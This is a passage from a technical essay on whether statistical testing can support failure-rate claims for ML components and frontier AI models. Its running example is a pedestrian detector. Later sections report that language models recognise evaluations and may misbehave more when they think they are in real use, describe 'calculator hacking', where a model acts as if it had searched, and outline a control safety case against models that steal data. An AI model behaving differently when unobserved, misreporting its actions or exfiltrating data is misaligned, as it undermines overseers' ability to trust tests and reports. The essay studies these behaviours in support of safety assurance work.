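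Some newer methods adapt automatically. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested random mixtures of 26 groups of images. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target on some mixtures, while the adaptive methods met it on all. A version that prepared for the worst group also met the target, but with far more coverage than necessary, which for B would mean more needless braking. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) compared methods on mixtures of clean and corrupted images. All reached 90% coverage overall, but the new methods gave larger sets to the less reliable images, which improved coverage on those images.

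A system that learns the right answer after each prediction can also adjust its threshold as it goes. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, use a rule that raises the threshold after each miss and lowers it slightly after each success. If α is the accepted miss rate, B the largest possible score and η the step size, then over any W consecutive predictions

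share of misses ≤ α + (B + η) / (ηW)

This guarantee holds for any shift, but if the step is a tenth of the largest score, the second term is 11/W, which allows 11 misses beyond the accepted rate in any period. That may be tolerable for a robot that misjudges the ground and can correct itself a moment later, but not for a car that misses pedestrians. The car would also have to find out about each miss.

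### Bounds for an unknown mix

If the carmaker can't estimate every weight, it may still be able to defend a maximum. Let T(x) be the probability of demand x in the test and w(x) its density ratio, OP(x) / T(x). If no demand is more than M times as common in use as in testing, then

pfd in use = Σₓ fail(x) × T(x) × w(x) ≤ M × pfd in testing

With M = 10, B needs a pfd of 1 in 100,000 in testing to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 in use. Showing this takes about 300,000 demands without a failure.

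A factor of ten is plausible, since open umbrellas at dusk are ten times as common in the rainier city as in the original example. The bound has to hold for every kind of demand on which B might fail, including kinds nobody has thought of.

Some demands may resemble nothing in the test, so no value of M is large enough for them. If they make up a share e of real demands, and B fails on all of them in the worst case, the bound becomes

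pfd in use ≤ M × pfd in testing + e

The carmaker therefore has to show that e is below 1 in 10,000, even if B is perfect on everything else. Suppose it splits both the allowance and the 5% of permitted doubt equally between the two terms. With M = 10, it needs about 738,000 failure-free test demands and about 74,000 demands from the new place, none of which may be unlike everything in the test.

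Those 74,000 demands are more than the 30,000 needed to test B directly in the new place. The indirect route makes sense only if checking whether a demand is familiar takes much less work than checking B's response, and the long test already exists or is easy to simulate. Someone also has to define "familiar", and an engineer might reasonably count a person with an umbrella as an ordinary pedestrian.

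Other worst-case methods use a distance between the whole distributions. The total variation distance τ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If B fails on a share p of test demands, it can fail on a share as high as p + τ in use. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) uses this kind of bound to account for differences between a simulator and the real system. Its conformal threshold exists only if the permitted miss rate is greater than τ. If the permitted rate is 1 in 10,000 and τ is half that, the minimum number of calibration cases doubles to about 20,000.

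Few real shifts are that small. A change from 10% to 40% night driving has a total variation distance of 0.3, so the bound allows B to fail on 30% of demands in the new country. If the mix within day and within night stays the same, the density-ratio bound allows only a fourfold increase in B's failure probability. A limit on ratios is much more useful for rare failures, because it rules out a tiny group of dangerous demands becoming common.

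*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applies the same theory to monitors that predict whether a robot or aircraft will break a safety rule. It assumes the designer knows an upper limit on the distance. The designer can measure the distance between prediction errors instead of between complete trajectories, because calculating an error from a trajectory never increases the distance. Showing that this distance is below 1 in 10,000 would still take more new demands than testing B directly.

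### Estimating errors without labels

Labelling is often the main expense of a new test, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. One method, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled test images to set a confidence threshold so that the number of images below it equals the number the model got wrong. The estimated error rate on new images is the share that fall below this threshold. If 1% of benchmark images and 3% of images from a new city fall below B's threshold, the estimate for the new city is 3%. *LanePerf* (2025) applies such estimates to road-lane detection and includes a related method that corrects the model's average confidence by a fixed offset.

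Both methods assume that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way in the new place as in testing. If B outputs "clear road" with high confidence when someone with an open umbrella is in the road, the estimate counts that as a success. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold would also depend on the single least confident image in every 10,000.

Other methods compare models' answers. If A and B give different answers on 3% of new images, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 3%. This requires no assumption about the shift, but it gives only a lower limit and misses every error the models share. To estimate accuracy itself, researchers plot how often pairs of models agree on new data against how often they agree on old data, and fit a line. They then assume that accuracy follows a line with the same slope and intercept, which lets them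 estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data, without new labels.

Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg proposed an upper bound in 2023. They train a critic, a second model that agrees with the first on old data and disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. Apart from sampling error, the bound is

error in use ≤ error in testing + disagreement in use − disagreement in testing

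The bound holds if the true answers differ from the model's answers by no more than the critic's answers do. A critic that can't express the umbrella fault would give a bound that is too low.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured Spearman's ρ between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and called a method effective if ρ was above 0.7. A selection of the results:

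| Shifted data | Confidence threshold, ρ | Agreement, ρ | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of a difficult subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods worked best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used to test them, and worst on subgroups for which the models had learned a misleading clue. For example, networks that associated blond hair with women confidently classified blond men as not blond. When the same team tested the methods on object categories without a strong misleading clue, the failures largely disappeared.

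Even the high correlations show only that a method can rank models by accuracy, not that it estimates their error rates accurately. *ODP-Bench* uses rank correlation partly because only a few of the methods estimate accuracy directly.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that evidence from the model under test alone becomes unreliable under shift, because that model's predictions are biased. The paper's method adds evidence from a large general-purpose model. This would expose B's umbrella fault only if the general-purpose model recognised the people B misses.

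### From winter to summer

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can reuse old evidence after a change of conditions as well as after a change of detector. In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied it to an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer in the same city. Their assessor holds three beliefs:

- 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
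- The same confidence about summer.
- 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter.

The third belief comes from counting adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility. They make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, although these shares alone don't determine the 90%.

The claim to support is a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per summer scenario. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the paper reports 84.4% confidence if there is no winter evidence and 89.9% after 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those figures are too high for a worst case, because the following prior satisfies all three beliefs and gives only 82.7% and 84.7%:

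| Prior probability | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

On this calculation, the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones, which is not far from the paper's own estimate of 120.

Reweighting would give the winter record much more credit than the Bayesian method does. Ordinary scenarios rise from 86% of driving in winter to 91% in summer, a ratio of 1.06, so 1,000 winter scenarios would count as about 945 summer ones if the mix within the ordinary and adverse groups stayed the same. The difference between the methods comes entirely from that assumption. Summer may bring low evening sun or crowds outside cafés, which a count of adverse scenarios can miss, and the Bayesian method leaves a 10%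 chance that summer is worse for any reason.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This is called evaluation awareness, and it acts as a distribution shift because signs of testing are part of the input. Even if a test contains every kind of request at its real frequency, those signs can still make its inputs differ from those in deployment.

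*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests were. GPT-5.2 was given complete records of its own behaviour and asked to classify each as a test or real use. It classified 98.9–100% of records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py.

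Suppose a model's behaviour depended on this judgement. Inputs that it judges to be real would make up at most 1.1% of the tests but 94.6% of use, so they would be at least 86 times as common in use as in testing. If the model recognised every test, no finite ratio would be large enough, and the tests would give no information about how it behaves when it believes it is in use.

A model can recognise a test without acting on it. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, according to the system card as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus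 4.6*. The model may therefore misbehave somewhat more in use than in tests, although thinking about tests may also help it recognise misuse.

Developers now limit what they conclude from such tests. Anthropic withheld full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The evaluation organisation Apollo went further, saying that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" either way (reported by Transformer).

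### Predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues also tried to remove signs that the model was being tested. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies became the forecast. After release, they used the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

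This produced 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates over three releases, from a study of about 1.3 million conversations. The team forecast GPT-5.4's rates before seeing the results, but GPT-5.1's and GPT-5.2's afterwards. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

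The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. If a forecast can be that far off, a forecast of 1 in 100,000 can't show that a model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

A much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Its advantage was clearer among categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it did better on 8 of 11.

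Most of the largest errors remained when Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment, which removed the difference in users' requests but kept the simulated environment. Changes in what users asked were therefore not the main source of these errors. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the main problem was a mismatch between the software that generated the test replies and the software used in the product, and has since fixed it.

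Tools make simulation harder because a coding agent's next step depends on files and services outside the conversation. In a separate experiment on OpenAI's internal coding agents, another model imitated the tools' responses. Its simulated sessions passed for real ones in 11.6% of paired comparisons. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the model had access to the original code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

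Outside researchers can't usually obtain a company's recent conversations. The average forecast based on the public WildChat collection was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI data.

The simulated conversations looked much more like real conversations than traditional tests did, and all three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. But the comparison used the same graders before and after release, so it can't reveal misbehaviour that the graders consistently overlook. It also excluded business accounts, access through other software and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

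A plain sample of this kind is likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million would have about a 90% chance of containing none. They suggest a form of importance sampling, but this can't reveal failures that arise only when a new model gains abilities that no earlier conversation called for.

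## Do any of these methods justify a probability number in an assurance argument?

Statistical testing, conformal prediction and the other methods give a failure rate only under certain assumptions, such as correct labels or a known operational profile. Safety engineers disagree about whether a number that depends on such assumptions belongs in an assurance argument.

People who discuss probability in assurance arguments are often talking about two different numbers. One describes the detector, as in "Detector B's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 10,000", and the other describes the assessor's confidence in that claim, as in "I am 95% sure". In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call work on the detector's number internal, because that number is part of the argument, and work on the assessor's number external, because the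 assessor adds it afterwards. An engineer can accept one of these numbers and reject the other.

### The case for stating a failure rate

System targets are numerical, so the parts need numbers too. A carmaker that has failure rates for every part of the braking system except the detector cannot show that the whole system meets its target.

This case is stronger for neural networks, because nobody expects them to be free of faults. Zhao and colleagues argue that claims about a network's inherent uncertainty are "naturally stated in probabilistic terms", whatever one thinks of probabilities for ordinary software. Dong and colleagues also think that machine learning requires probabilistic claims.

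Leaving numbers out also has drawbacks. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. Similarly, an assessor who reads that a detector is "highly reliable" cannot tell what failure probability the writer had in mind.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that testing can prove little about ultra-reliable software, but they did not conclude that certification can do without numbers. They wrote that the approach used for airliners, which is to judge software good enough on other grounds, "falls far short of providing the assurance needed" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

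The limits of testing can also be a reason to set a looser target for the network. Zhao and colleagues expect most critical systems to have a backup, so they derive the network's target from the requirement for the whole system. How much looser that target can be is an open problem, because the network and the backup may fail together.

### The case against failure rates for software

Daniels and Tudor defend the approach used for airliners. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers assign software a level based on the harm its failure could cause, and higher levels require meeting more objectives. Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical, and 26 for Level D. According to the standard, reaching a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

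They mainly object to assuming that a program has the same chance of success on every run. Suppose a program counts its runs, and the counter returns to zero after 65,535, causing a wrong answer. After 65,535 runs without a failure, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 4.6 in 100,000, yet the next run is certain to fail. If the counter keeps cycling, the limit correctly bounds the long-run failure rate of 1 in 65,536, but it isn't useful for predicting the next run. If a carmaker started a whole fleet on the same day, all the cars could fail together.

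In another of their examples, a program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails the next day. The problem here is the sampling, because the test period left out one kind of day. Daniels and Tudor anticipate this objection and reply that engineers can rarely identify everything in the environment that their software depends on. The umbrella fault supports their reply, because nobody testing detector B would think of sampling umbrellas at dusk.

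They allow an exception for simple software with no memory, such as some safety interlocks. A trained detector that never changes and handles each image separately is closer to this exception than most software, though a system that tracks pedestrians across images has memory.

Daniels and Tudor recommend better requirements and formal proof instead of failure rates. They point out that after nearly 30 years, no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed under DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, failed to implement its requirements. This record is strong, but it is itself a statistical argument from operating experience. The record also excludes accidents in which software correctly implemented dangerous requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

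The alternative is hard to apply to a neural network because no written requirement defines what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. According to the National Academies, the data specify what a learned component should do, and that specification is always incomplete. So a carmaker that accepts Daniels and Tudor's objections still lacks a way to show that B is good enough.

### Calculating confidence in an argument

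*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviews 12 techniques for calculating how much confidence an assessor should have in a safety argument. Five use Bayesian networks, which link probabilities in a diagram. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish disbelief from lack of evidence, and one uses weighted averages.

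Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples and then changed them to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found implausible answers for nine techniques and could not test the other three this way because the papers for those three offered no suitable example.

Graydon and Holloway examined an argument for the claim that a system's 21 hazards were under control. When the evidence about one hazard became strongly unfavourable, the calculated support for the claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, support fell to 0.08.

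There was little evidence that any of the techniques worked. The inventors of one ran an experiment with 31 students but used the same data to set the technique's parameters and to test it. In a survey about another, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different assessors get similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

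Their findings count against using such scores to decide whether a system may go into service. This objection does not apply to a failure rate calculated from test results, because that rate is based on counted failures rather than opinions about evidence.

### Listing the doubts before calculating

In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, engineers calculate numerical confidence only after they have assessed the argument itself. They first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that each claim follows from the claims below it. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong, and must refute each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible.

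B's test contained no open umbrellas at dusk, which is a defeater for the claim that the test represents real use. The risk is not negligible, because such umbrellas could account for half of the permitted failures. The carmaker would have to test B on them before anyone calculated a confidence score.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this order answers the counterexamples. An argument with strongly unfavourable evidence about one hazard would fail the logical check, so averaging could not hide the problem. They also multiply confidence in a step's evidence by confidence in the conditions the step relies on. The table compares their method with a Bayesian-network technique that Graydon and Holloway tested, using the argument that a system is safe because its listed hazards have been eliminated. This argument works only if the list is complete. Confidence in the rest of the argument is 90%.

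| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, tested technique | Confidence in safety, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

Multiplication gives much more sensible answers, and Assurance 2.0 would reject the argument in the bottom row before calculating anything.

Other parts of the method are easier to question. It can average confidence across subclaims that cover separate parts of a problem. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% then give 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor would have less confidence in each small piece of evidence than in the whole. That is reasonable, but the formula does not require the assessor to lower the figures. The method still needs the kind of testing that Graydon and Holloway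 proposed. Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge that few practitioners in surveys and interviews were enthusiastic about quantitative methods.

Benjamin Herd and Simon Burton use subjective logic to keep doubt about a machine-learning metric separate from its value. Herd and colleagues, who build on that work, describe an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A base rate gives the probability to assume where there is no evidence, and

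expected success rate = belief + base rate × uncertainty

After 30,000 demands without a failure, belief in B's success is 0.99993 and uncertainty is 0.00007. If the assessor trusts the test only 95%, subjective logic's rule for discounting evidence lowers belief to about 0.95 and raises uncertainty to about 0.05. B's expected failure rate is then 250 in 10,000 with a base rate of 50%, and 0.5 in 10,000 with a base rate of 99.9%. The three numbers show the assessor's doubt clearly, but the expected failure rate now depends almost entirely on the base rate, which is what the assessor assumes about B if the test is worthless.

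The choice of metric needs its own justification. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) suggests that no single set of metrics will suit every application, and recommends that researchers who propose a safety method show that it reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Of the standards, IEC 61508 is the most open to failure rates for software. It recommends statistical testing, and an annex lists how many failure-free demands software needs for each safety integrity level. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the list:

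| Level | Demands for 95% confidence | Demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 1 | 300 | 460 |

These figures come from applying the zero-failure formula to the strictest end of each band. Detector A's record of 4,603 demands would match SIL 2 at 99% confidence, and the 30,000 demands that B needs would match SIL 3 at 95%. But the annex is only informative, so nobody has to follow it, and it covers existing software with a history of use.

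Several documents apply to cars and other autonomous products, as Salako and Muhammad and the National Academies describe:

| Document | Subject | Main demand on the maker |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning vehicle electronics | Rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and match the rigour of development to the rating |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a function's limitations when nothing has malfunctioned | Use design, testing and monitoring to avoid unreasonable risk |
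| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in vehicles | Build a convincing assurance argument, using adapted versions of the two standards above |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning |

ISO 21448 covers the umbrella fault because no part of the detector has broken. An ISO 26262 rating does not directly give a detector a probability of failure on demand (pfd), so Salako and Muhammad had to choose an illustrative target themselves for an example with the top rating.

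UL 4600 also requires the evidence itself to be valid. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) treats that validity as something that can change after release, so its method updates confidence in the argument while the system is in use.

ISO and IEC published a general technical report on AI in functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. They began work on ISO/IEC TS 22440 to turn that guidance into requirements.

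Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for applications that assist people or work alongside them. The guidance relies on "learning assurance", which covers how developers collect data and train a model. EASA also managed a two-year research project to find concrete ways of complying with the guidance.

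SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the planned industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. EUROCAE's *WG-114* committee page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

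The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components do not meet safety-critical standards, because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Their report recommends setting an accuracy target for each driving scenario, so that poor results in rare conditions are not hidden by good results in common ones. It also recommends that a separate team collect the test data, and that the car slow down when its detections are uncertain.

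These measures still assume that the unfamiliar objects used to test a car represent the ones it will meet later, and nobody can check this before release. The car should detect unfamiliar objects, but engineers can test this only with objects they have thought of.

### The claims behind one number

A carmaker that wants to write "B's pfd is at most 1 in 10,000" in a safety case has to support at least seven other claims:

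| Claim | What could make it false for B |
|---|---|
| The definition of failure is right | The test counts a detection that comes too late as a success |
| The operational profile is right | Night demands are twice as common as the carmaker assumed |
| The test is a fair sample of the profile | Nobody sampled open umbrellas at dusk |
| The labels are right | Annotators overlook the same people as B |
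| The statistical model is right | Failures come in runs, so demands are not independent |
| The result carries over to the road | The production car has a different camera |
| Monitoring will reveal any change | Nobody records a pedestrian who jumps clear |

Published argument templates cover parts of this list. Dong and colleagues provide a template for arguing that the assessor has rigorously carried out each of the four steps of their reliability model. Zhao and colleagues use evidence from development, such as formal checks on the network, to support an initial belief about the pfd, and then use operating data to raise confidence in it. Their template has a separate branch for the statistical model's assumptions.

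That branch matters because experts can misjudge an assumption. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues wrote that dependence between demands was believed to have a negligible effect when failures are rare, but they called for more study. In a model Salako and Zhao published in 2022, runs of failures could make B's test ten times as long.

### What 5% doubt does to a claim of 1 in 10,000

If the assessor has 5% doubt about one of the seven claims, such as that the labels are accurate, the effect of that doubt depends on what the safety case has to show.

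The braking requirement specifies 95% confidence in a limit. If the assessor treats that figure as a personal probability, a test of 30,000 demands uses up all of the permitted 5% doubt. Adding 5% doubt about the labels leaves only 90% confidence. The carmaker could extend the test to 46,000 demands, which gives 99% confidence and leaves 4% doubt for the seven claims, or about 0.6% each. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding up doubts throughout an argument, because confidence in the main claim always comes out very low. Adding them is safe here, since the number depends on all seven claims being true.

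A 95% limit puts no restriction on how badly B performs in the other 5% of cases. The expected pfd, which determines how many pedestrians B is likely to miss, includes those cases:

expected pfd = P(claims true) × pfd if true + P(claims false) × pfd if false

Bloomfield and Rushby give the same formula for risk in general. With 5% doubt, and a pfd of 1 in 10,000 if the claims are true, the results are:

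| B's pfd if the doubtful claim is false | Expected pfd |
|---|---|
| 1 (B always fails) | 501 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.45 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the failure rate could be anything when a claim is false, the doubt adds 500 times as much to the expected pfd as the failure rate the carmaker established. Even if B's pfd is only half the limit when the claims are true, the assessor's doubt would have to be below about 1 in 20,000 to keep the expected pfd within the limit, and nobody can be that sure of a labelling procedure.

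The failure rate is therefore justified only as a conditional claim. Testing can support the statement "If these seven claims are true, B's pfd is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence." Dropping the condition requires evidence about what happens when a claim is false.

### Limiting the consequences of a mistake

Defenders of numbers reply that the top row of the table is unrealistic, because a false claim about labels rarely means that a detector misses everyone. If the carmaker can show that B's pfd is at most 1 in 1,000 when the claim is false and at most 0.5 in 10,000 when it is true, the expected pfd is at most 0.98 in 10,000, which is within the limit.

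Running detector A alongside B could supply such a backstop. But there is also a 1% chance that A's limit of 1 in 1,000 is wrong, which could add another 100 in 10,000 by the same arithmetic. Other measures reduce harm without relying on a failure rate, such as a low speed limit during the first months, which makes each missed pedestrian less likely to die.

The carmaker can also collect evidence on the road before B controls anything. In shadow mode, B processes real camera images while another system or a driver controls the brakes, so its mistakes are harmless. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that B's pfd is at most 1 in 10,000 and that it could be anything otherwise. The worst-case expected pfd falls quickly as B handles real demands:

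| Real demands without a failure | Worst-case expected pfd |
|---|---|
| 0 | 501 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 19 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.02 in 10,000 |

At one demand per 1,000 miles, 1,000 demands take a million miles, which 10,000 cars would cover in a few days. That distance is far less than the 30 million miles needed to establish the failure rate from scratch, because the road data only have to rule out large errors in the earlier test.

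The reply works only for mistakes that monitoring can reveal. If the same program labels both the test data and the road data, a clean road record does not reduce the doubt about the labels. The carmaker needs an independent sign that someone was there, such as a driver braking when B has detected nobody.

Once B controls the brakes, the carmaker can release it in stages, so that a small first stage limits the risk while evidence for a larger one accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", a method by Peter Bishop and colleagues that uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to predict failure-free operation over a limited future period. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that B's pfd is at most 1 in 100,000 and assumes the worst otherwise. Before any real demands, the guaranteed chance that B handles the next 1,000 without a failure is 89%. After 1,000 successes,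 it is 96% for the next 1,000 but only 84% for the next 10,000.

Zhao and colleagues propose something similar for systems that lack enough evidence at release. The operator accepts the risk and keeps it low by restricting use, then relaxes the restrictions as confidence grows. B might operate only on dry days in one city at first. Each relaxation changes the operational profile, so operation without failures on dry days supports only part of the case for driving at night.

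### Safety cases for frontier AI models

Developers have begun to write safety cases for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Many end in a yes-or-no claim, such as that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model could not give much help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence, but trying helped them improve the argument.

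In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues came closer to a failure probability, in this case for a model that might steal data from the company using it. A team of testers builds models that try to steal data in a copy of the working environment, and the developer uses the results to cautiously predict the probability of theft in real use. Because this is a stress test, the developer doesn't need to know how often a real model would attempt theft. The argument does require the testers to be at least as good at stealing data as the real model, and the safeguards to work as well in use as in the test.

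Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 gave its overall conclusion in words, describing the risk as very low but not completely negligible.

Measured rates are easier to obtain for common misbehaviour. A safety case could include the forecasts that Williams and colleagues made for OpenAI's models as estimates, if it also stated their error of up to 21-fold. Such forecasts are much less useful for a catastrophic failure that nobody has observed, or for deliberate misuse. Unlike a pedestrian whose umbrella B cannot recognise, an attacker searches for failures and can keep rewording a request until the model gives a harmful answer. The frequency of dangerous requests then depends partly on the model's weaknesses, so a usage profile measured before release may not describe how the model is used afterwards.
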